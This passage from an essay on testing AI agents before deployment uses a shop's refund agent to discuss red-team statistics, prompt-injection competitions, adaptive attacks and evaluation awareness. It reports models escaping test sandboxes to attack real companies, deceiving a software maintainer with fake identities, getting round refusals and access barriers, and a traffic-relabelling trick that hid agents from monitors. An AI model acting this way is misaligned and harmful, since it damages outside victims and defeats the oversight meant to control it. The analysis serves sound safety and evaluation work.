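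NVIDIA's recommendations are more about what to build than when to test. Its red team repeatedly found four weaknesses: agents that anyone on the internal network could use, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted outgoing connections, and passwords or keys in plain text. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many had each weakness. The shop can still check for all four before paying for a red team.

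For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's framework says the company will update its risk report if "integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The company also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The commitment on integrations requires OpenAI to reassess a risk that has grown, but not to test each connection before making it. It applies to OpenAI's own systems, so a shop that gave an OpenAI model a refund tool would not trigger it. The framework also concerns harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

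The European code names red-teaming as one of several possible ways to evaluate a model. As CSET explains, developers go through the full risk process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the code also requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at appropriate trigger points. The code lets developers decide whether a new integration is one of those points.

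California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI wrote its document partly to comply. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year and to describe how they use third parties to assess such risks. Neither law covers the shop, and even if one did, the shop might change its agent's tools ten times between audits.

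### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, the largest developers began moving towards assessors who work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators whose access to internal systems, staff and documents is similar to an employee's.

A trial at Anthropic in March shows why this access matters. One member of the non-profit METR spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its own agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from the coding agent Claude Code, so changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitors. An outsider testing the model over the internet would have had little chance of finding this. Assessors had less access at OpenAI in the summer. METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved in the July incident,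 and their planned two days on site grew to six.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

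Charnock and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or become close to its staff. They recommend that assessors disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between assessments, and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. Each remedy has drawbacks, because few people have the necessary expertise and a new assessor has to learn the company's systems.

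Access and publication matter as much as personal ties. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to get any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI says access depends on "what each evaluation needs", which leaves open who decides what is needed. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to control their own reports. The developer would have only narrow rights to redact, and the report would note any redaction that affects its conclusions. METR's earlier complaint that OpenAI had redacted shareable findings shows why this control matters. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it seems closer to a specialist contractor than an inspector.

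Even fully independent assessors would not carry out the rule for the shop, because they examine how a developer trains, monitors and restricts its models, not what happens when a customer adds a tool. Their methods could still be useful. Where continuous assessment isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that could prompt a new review, including increased tool access and changes to agents' permissions. These events are similar to the new connections covered by the rule, but they involve agents that developers use internally.

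### The case against the rule

Cost is a serious objection. If two testers work for ten days at $1,000 a day each, the shop pays $20,000. Its limit for wrong refunds is $25 a day, or about $9,100 a year, so the test costs more than twice the annual loss it is meant to control. The case for testing depends on rarer harms. If a misled agent could sometimes obtain a staff credential, the expected loss in the earlier example was $102.25 a day, or about $37,000 a year. If the testers found this route, the test would pay for itself in about seven months. The refund figures also leave out disclosed addresses and stolen card details.

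The number of combinations is a smaller problem for the shop than for a company that sells a general-purpose assistant, because the shop has to test only the configuration it intends to connect. If an assistant's users can switch 20 optional tools on or off, there are more than a million (2²⁰) combinations for each model. The company could test all 190 pairs, but it would miss harm that requires three tools. It could also forbid dangerous combinations, for example by preventing an agent that reads private files from sending anything outside, but users would then lose some of the convenience they bought the assistant for.

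Delaying a change for testing can make a system less safe. Suppose the maker of the shop's payment software releases a patch for a security flaw. If the patch counts as a change and the tests take two weeks, a strict rule would make the shop either run the agent on flawed software or go without it. A workable rule would let the shop install the patch immediately and have clerks take over refunds from the agent until the tests are complete.

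Some faults appear only in use. Charnock and colleagues point out that models may behave differently in situations that never arose in training, and the employees who first used OpenAI's long-running model found failures that its tests had missed. This is a good reason to keep checking a model after it passes its tests, but a weaker reason not to test first, because the staged steps include real use and a month of real tickets may contain very few attacks.

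Most of these objections are weaker if the amount of testing depends on the possible harm. An agent that can only look up the shop's opening hours might need an hour of automated tests. The refund agent would go through the five steps, and an agent that paid suppliers up to $100,000 would need an outside team and a long trial. The shop should base the amount of testing on the worst outcome the agent could cause, because the expected loss depends on failure rates nobody has measured yet.

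Somebody still has to judge the worst outcome before the tests begin, and that judgement assumes that the agent can't gain further rights. A code runner used to sort tickets by topic looks nearly harmless, so the shop might give it the one-hour test. But if the same machine also holds a staff credential, the worst outcome is the $20,000 loss.

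## What a clean red-team result proves

Suppose the shop's testers write 300 hostile tickets and the agent handles all of them safely. The result supports an upper limit on how often the agent fails, but it doesn't show that the agent is secure. Even that limit holds only if the 300 tickets resemble the ones that fraudsters will send.

### The limit after zero failures

Let p be the chance that one hostile ticket leads to a harmful action. Assume that p is the same for every ticket and that the outcome of one ticket doesn't affect the next. The chance that the agent handles n tickets without a single failure is then

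(1 − p)ⁿ.

The worse the agent, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n clean tickets is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean tickets, the limit is 0.99%. An agent that failed on 1% of hostile tickets would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300.

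The true failure rate could be far below the 1% limit. The limit also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test. If the agent had failed once in the 300 tickets, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The shop will tolerate one disclosed address a year, or one in 3.65 million tickets. To show that it meets this limit, it would need about 11 million clean tickets, as many as its customers send in three years.

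The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the same arithmetic gives a 95% upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate. Many attempts at each scenario would give more confidence about those 129, but not much more about scenarios that weren't tested.

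A limit also applies only to the configuration tested. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, a result that gives a limit of 1.5%. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### An attacker who tries again

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but a fraudster whose ticket fails can write another. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

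1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

So an agent that handles 300 test tickets without a failure could still lose to a persistent fraudster more often than not. To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 1%, the shop would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and roughly 30,000 clean trials to support that figure.

Measured success rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares published figures for Anthropic's models with the formula's predictions from the first-attempt success rate. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures from the system card. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

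| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Part of the gap probably arises because each rate is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on one task and never on another, so the average for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 87% chance of success on the first task and none on the second. The average is then 43%, compared with 63% if each attempt had a 1% chance on both tasks. A shop that doesn't know which task its refund tool resembles can't assume its own risk is as low as the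 average.

### What flight software had already shown

Engineers faced the same arithmetic with flight software long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long NASA would have to run such software to confirm that it had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that only just met this standard would fail about once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

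Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten it enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed bugs, then extrapolated to the required rate. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and testers can run ten a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. The shop is closer to this case than to an aircraft. It can run hundreds of copies of its agent against simulated tools. At a hypothetical two cents a ticket, three million tickets would cost $60,000, though somebody would still have to check all the outcomes.

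Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that software which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justifies only even odds of another thousand without one. If the shop's agent handles 100 real tickets a day for 30 days without breaking a rule, the odds are even that it will handle another 3,000 without breaking one. If the owner then went straight to 10,000 tickets a day, the agent would handle those 3,000 in about seven hours.

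An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, but must have a basis for it. Someone who claims a typical wait of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed that figure before the test. A good record with earlier products adds less than people expect. If a developer's last five agents all met their targets, the same approach gives the sixth a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of meeting its own. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing.

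The shop therefore has to support its strongest claims mainly with evidence other than trials, such as the payment service's own rules, which engineers can inspect.

### Attackers who adapt

Littlewood and Strigini warned that all such predictions require test inputs that are statistically representative of the inputs in use, and that a product's reliability is specific to its environment. Fraudsters look for whatever the shop failed to test, whereas the weather that flight software faces doesn't adapt to the software's weaknesses.

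Testers may also have tried fewer distinct attacks than their ticket count suggests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of red-team findings may contain one attack repeated many times. If the shop's 300 tickets are variations on ten ideas, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have run only ten independent trials. The 95% limit then rises from 1% to 26%. Having a model generate three million tickets would make this problem worse unless the model also produced new ideas.

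Public competitions address the shortage of attack ideas by paying outsiders to attack the models. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts reviewed appeals.

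The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and they broke every model repeatedly. Attacks through planted content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions such as an unauthorized purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A shop that tested its agent only against hostile customers, and not against planted text such as delivery notes in order records, would have missed the kind of attack that agents of that time resisted least.

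Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them. One attempt per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that were not in the competition. A fraudster can therefore reuse attacks that other people wrote, and may need very little skill.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their original evaluations, most of these defences reportedly stopped almost all attacks. Those evaluations had usually used a fixed collection of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and used the result of each attempt to improve the next. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the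 time against most of the 12 defences.

Spotlighting marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. In a standard test with fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%. If 3 out of 300 such attacks had succeeded, a tester would have correctly calculated an upper limit of about 2.6%, but that limit would have applied only to the collection of old attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

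Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to beat. Someone seeking a $50 refund would not make the same effort. But the study also included a competition with over 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, including those in which all the fixed attacks had failed.

### Results from 2026

The models in those studies are now old, and the best current ones resist attacks much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition with a stricter definition of success. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if judges found that the planted text had made the agent act harmfully and that the agent's final message to the user showed no sign of this. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts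 on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants did not appear to be running out of ideas. A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. A company that hired two average testers could easily get a clean result on a model that two of those skilled people would attack successfully.

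The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants saw the conversation up to the point of their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their attack success rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adjust their approach over several turns with the same agent, as a customer with an open ticket could.

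Gray Swan has continued the series, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Developers now use attacks from these rounds as a benchmark, usually reporting the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Opus 5 card that Schneier quotes reports 20.0% for Sol. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings, so the shop should not treat either number as a fixed property of the model.

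Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* collects reports on 78 models. In the results that iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarizes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The choice of model is therefore one of the shop's most important safety decisions. But even with Gemini 4 Argon, about one in 43 sets of 15 attempts would succeed, and none of the tested attempts involved the shop's own tools.

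A model can get better results on its developer's own tests than on an outsider's. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer that sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. In OpenAI's internal tests with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions. If failures were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a model trained against one attacker may have learned that attacker's patterns. OpenAI partly addresses this in its jailbreak tests, where half of the fixed prompts come from an attacker it kept out of training.

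### When the model recognizes a test

Even perfectly chosen attacks reveal little if the agent behaves differently when nobody is testing it. A model has evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is, or may be, in a test. Such a model might follow rules it would otherwise break, or take risks because it assumes nothing is real.

More trials do not solve this problem. Suppose that the shop's model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes half of the 300 tickets. Then only 150 trials are evidence about real use, and the 95% limit doubles to 2%. If the model recognizes every test ticket, even three million clean results provide no evidence about real use.

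Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Evaluation awareness has since become more common in finished models. According to the GPT-6 Astra System Card, Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Anthropic also reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8.

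Apollo's tests of Astra show that a clean result can be weak evidence. In one test, the model had a chance to falsify research data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but never in another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. Zero failures in 20,000 runs gives a 95% upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate under those instructions. But Apollo, which had only three days for all its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

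OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using real work. It had Astra generate the next turn in 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to coding agents, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but its reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, which suggests that it did not improve only because it suspected it was being tested.

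That check depends on the model writing down what it has noticed. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating details. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so the measured shares could be too low.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence that it would attack real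 systems.

AISI did not dismiss the result, because models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions. Similarly, an agent at the shop could mistake a strange but genuine ticket for a test and pay the refund because it assumes the money isn't real.

The shop can at least avoid making its tests obvious. Testers can start from old tickets with the names changed, use order numbers in the normal range, and mix hostile tickets with ordinary complaints. If the supplier shows the model's reasoning, testers should also record how often that reasoning mentions a test.

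### Failures found and failures missed

A single failure refutes the claim that something cannot happen, so a report of one doesn't need a success rate. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives no success rates for the two tests it describes, which an IBM team ran on commercial agent products in 2025. One product was an assistant that analysed software faults and suggested repairs. The testers found that an outsider who could only file a fault report could get the assistant to run the outsider's commands on the company's servers.

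The assistant's developers had relied on users to approve its work, on a list of permitted commands, and on infrastructure that had been safe enough for ordinary applications. The testers got past all of these. Access to the product's code sped up their work, but Eykholt and colleagues believe a determined outsider could have worked out much of the same information. An outsider could also have practised on their own repositories before attacking anyone else's. Tests of the model alone could have shown a high refusal rate without revealing the weaknesses in the software around it.

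Claims about failure rates are harder to refute than claims that a failure never happens. If the shop claims that its agent fails on less than 1% of hostile tickets, one failure in 300 doesn't contradict this, because an agent with a rate of exactly 1% would fail three times on average. The testers would need seven failures to reject the claim with 95% confidence. If the shop instead claims that the payment service always rejects refunds over the limit, a single such refund being paid would refute it.

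A clean result supports a claim only as far as the testers searched hard and made the tests realistic. "No failures in 300 tickets" could describe a month's work by experienced attackers or an afternoon with a list of attacks from the internet. The shop's safety case should state how many different attacks the testers tried, how often they repeated each one, how they adapted after a failed attempt, how long they worked, and what they could see of the system.

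Testers can learn more from each trial by starting it at the moment when the agent is most likely to go wrong. OpenAI did this in two tests without its usual safeguards. One began just after a second model had blocked a command as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The other began when the agent met a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the support agent does the same thing when it pays $80 in two parts. The shop could start 300 runs immediately after the payment service has rejected the refund for the coffee grinder. At a rate like Astra's 19%, the fault would probably appear within the first dozen runs.

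The staff credential calls for the same method. In the expected-loss calculation, the shop could tolerate the agent obtaining that credential in fewer than one in 44 successful attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the testers would need about 130 successful attacks in which the agent never obtained it. If only 1% of attacks succeed, they would have to send about 13,000 hostile tickets. They could instead start 130 runs with an agent that has already accepted an attacker's instructions, and check whether it obtains the credential. Even if it never did, the runs would cover only the routes this model looked for, on the systems the testers had thought to copy.

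## Keeping the tests away from real systems

In the 130 runs that test for a route to the staff credential, there must be a credential for the agent to find. If the testers use the real one, an attack that succeeds in the test also succeeds against the shop, but if they use a copy that gives no real access, the result depends on how closely the copy and its surroundings resemble the originals. Every test before approval has the same difficulty, because the tools must work well enough for the agent to behave as it would in use, yet nothing it does may affect a customer, a bank or a stranger.

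In 2026, several of the most experienced AI testing organizations failed to keep their tests away from real systems. The agents they were testing broke into real companies and tried to deceive real people.

### What each stand-in leaves out

Simulated tools are the safest choice, and testers can use them even with a model they know to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 flawed exercises that models could pass by cheating, then testing it while another model simulated every tool. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. None of the released models Anthropic tested in the same scenarios behaved as badly.

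But a simulated payment service contains only the faults its author thought to include. If nobody at the shop has thought of two simultaneous refunds, the simulation won't reproduce the real service's mistake in handling them. A replica would, because it runs the real software. Replicas take more work to maintain, though, and when one fails, the model may act on the real system instead. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A replica therefore needs a barrier that keeps the model away from the real system even when the replica fails.

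Recorded web pages let an agent read widely without sending requests to anyone's server. They can't process a form, log anyone in or change between visits, so a recorded courier page would always show the same lamp as out for delivery. An agent can also attack the software that stores the pages. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's September guidance names the internet cache as a service that developers should red-team.

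Testing a model on live systems under supervision is fully realistic, but the model's actions can cause real harm. Such testing is safe only if a monitor or a person can block a harmful request before the harness executes it.

A small oversight can let an agent in a replica reach real people. If the shop's testers made test tickets from old ones and changed the names but not the email addresses, the agent's replies would go to real customers. Even an address that a tester invents may belong to somebody.

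### Breaches that nobody noticed

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in, or connected to, test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for their developers.

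Anthropic had intended complete isolation. Its instructions told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online, and neither company knew. The models reacted differently to signs that they had left the exercise:

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
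| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows from its database | Recognized in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package it had published | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model, one run | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

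Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then treated the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That describes fairly how the models got online, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued to act against a company it had recognized as real. By the end of August, Anthropic had also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

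The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. A later search brought the total to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

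SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar case involving OpenAI, in a test by Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all came from the same problem in one test scenario. An evaluator's mistake can thus affect several developers. The column recommends that evaluators record each run's configuration so that customers can check months later whether a fault affected their results.

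Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorized actions by agents during training or tests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Such delays matter because an organization that hasn't noticed a breach won't know to change its passwords until someone tells it.

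### A connection left open on purpose

AISI had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access, which they needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking attempts, to measure the models' full capabilities.

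In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

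AISI had not put a technical barrier between the agents and the public. It intended the scope of the exercise to be the boundary, but the instructions did not forbid the agents to go beyond it by using the internet or deceiving people. Supervision also failed, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The alarm came from its general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

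Some of the instructions also contained an error that led agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, which gave them more reason to look for a prohibited one. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the models were also at fault.

If each run used a single model, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These figures are not reliable estimates for a new run, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

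AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The unsanctioned actions began four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

### Rules for the test environment

Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default and to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the task has a solution and to use a monitor that can end a run when the model goes outside its scope.

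One of the changes only requires rewording the instructions, which should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence states a fact, which was false in the July tests, and doesn't forbid anything, so a model that discovers it has access breaks no rule by going online.

Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape from the sandbox before the evaluation starts, under close human supervision and without an internet connection. Anthropic recommends putting the sandbox inside a second one where possible, since the attempt might succeed.

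On 12 November, Australia's ASD published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organizations that test AI for cyber security work. It focuses on agents that have tools, credentials or network access, and on tests with reduced safeguards. ASD recommends threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools or access. It also recommends narrow permissions, short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and emergency shutdown rehearsals.

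ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the summer's incidents support this advice. Anthropic's prompts were wrong about the internet, AISI's prompts did not limit internet use, and both organizations had removed some of the usual safeguards for their tests.

The support agent's testers could follow most of the guidance in a day, although it is not written for shops. By tracing where each tool's output could go, they would probably find the customers' email addresses left in the old tickets. A credential that works only on the replica and expires that evening would limit the damage from a wrong setting. For example, if someone accidentally connected the agent to the real payment service, the service would reject its requests.

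Three American agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October. The practices include a strict allowlist, which blocks all network destinations except those listed, and a monitored gateway for permitted traffic. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) adds that testing should start or resume only when an organization's leaders accept the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that operators should check that the monitors, allowlist and shutdown mechanism work before restarting agents.

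### Cutting off the live internet

In October, Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. A wider review had found models acting in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others.

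OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train its frontier models without internet access. It has built a large collection of stored web content for them to use instead. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the change as a safety measure that follows a series of incidents. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the block until it judges its safeguards adequate.

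Cutting off a test environment's internet access completely is difficult. After July, OpenAI had reduced the connections out of its training and test environments but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. It then had AI agents attack these services. According to Business Standard, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service, and these gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened its network restrictions. A safety case that claims a test environment is offline therefore needs evidence for that claim.

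Isolation can also be expensive. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that separating AI data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in security would justify the cost to a company that did this alone. Training on stored web pages avoids part of that cost, but nobody yet knows how well it compares with training on the live internet.

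### What an offline test cannot show

Offline tests reveal less about how an agent behaves online. In Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. A properly sealed exercise would have contained no evidence of a real target, so the testers would have seen only an attack. They would not have learned that this model was prepared to stop when Opus 4.7 was not.

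This is a real loss, but it does not justify testing an unapproved agent on the open internet, where an agent that fails to stop may break into a stranger's system. Testers can recover some of the information by planting evidence in a replica, such as files that plainly belong to a company outside the exercise. The result would be weaker evidence than one from a real system, because a model that suspects a trick may behave better. The test would still expose a model that reads the files and carries on.

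Developers can restore access in stages for tests that require the live internet. After the July incident, OpenAI paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then assessed the remaining workloads one by one. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations with a monitor that blocks suspicious calls before they run, and its outside testers resumed under the new rules. If an outside test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

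These steps restored testing and code execution but not general access to the live internet. On 18 November, OpenAI still described its frontier training as offline, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced an end to its October restriction. Both companies have said that better safeguards could change this, but they describe the safeguards needed as "adequate" and "reliable", which lets them decide for themselves when the safeguards are good enough.

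The shop can set a more definite condition. If it wants the agent to read couriers' tracking pages, the agent could start with recorded pages while testers try to send customers' details out through a gateway that allows only three couriers' sites. The shop would switch to live pages once the gateway had blocked every attempt on a list the testers wrote beforehand, and it would return to recorded pages if a courier changed its site.

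## Privilege, permission and authority

A gateway that allows only three couriers' sites controls where the support agent can send requests, but not what it does on those sites. A courier's tracking page may let anyone with the tracking number redirect a parcel, but nobody at the shop said that the agent could do this. To decide whether an agent that redirects a parcel has acquired a privilege, the shop needs a record of what it granted and a rule about whose grants count.

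### Who may do what

The usual record is an access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. Each row is a subject, meaning a person or program that acts, and each column is an object, meaning something that subjects act on. The cell A[s, o] lists what subject s may do to object o. For the shop, it might look like this:

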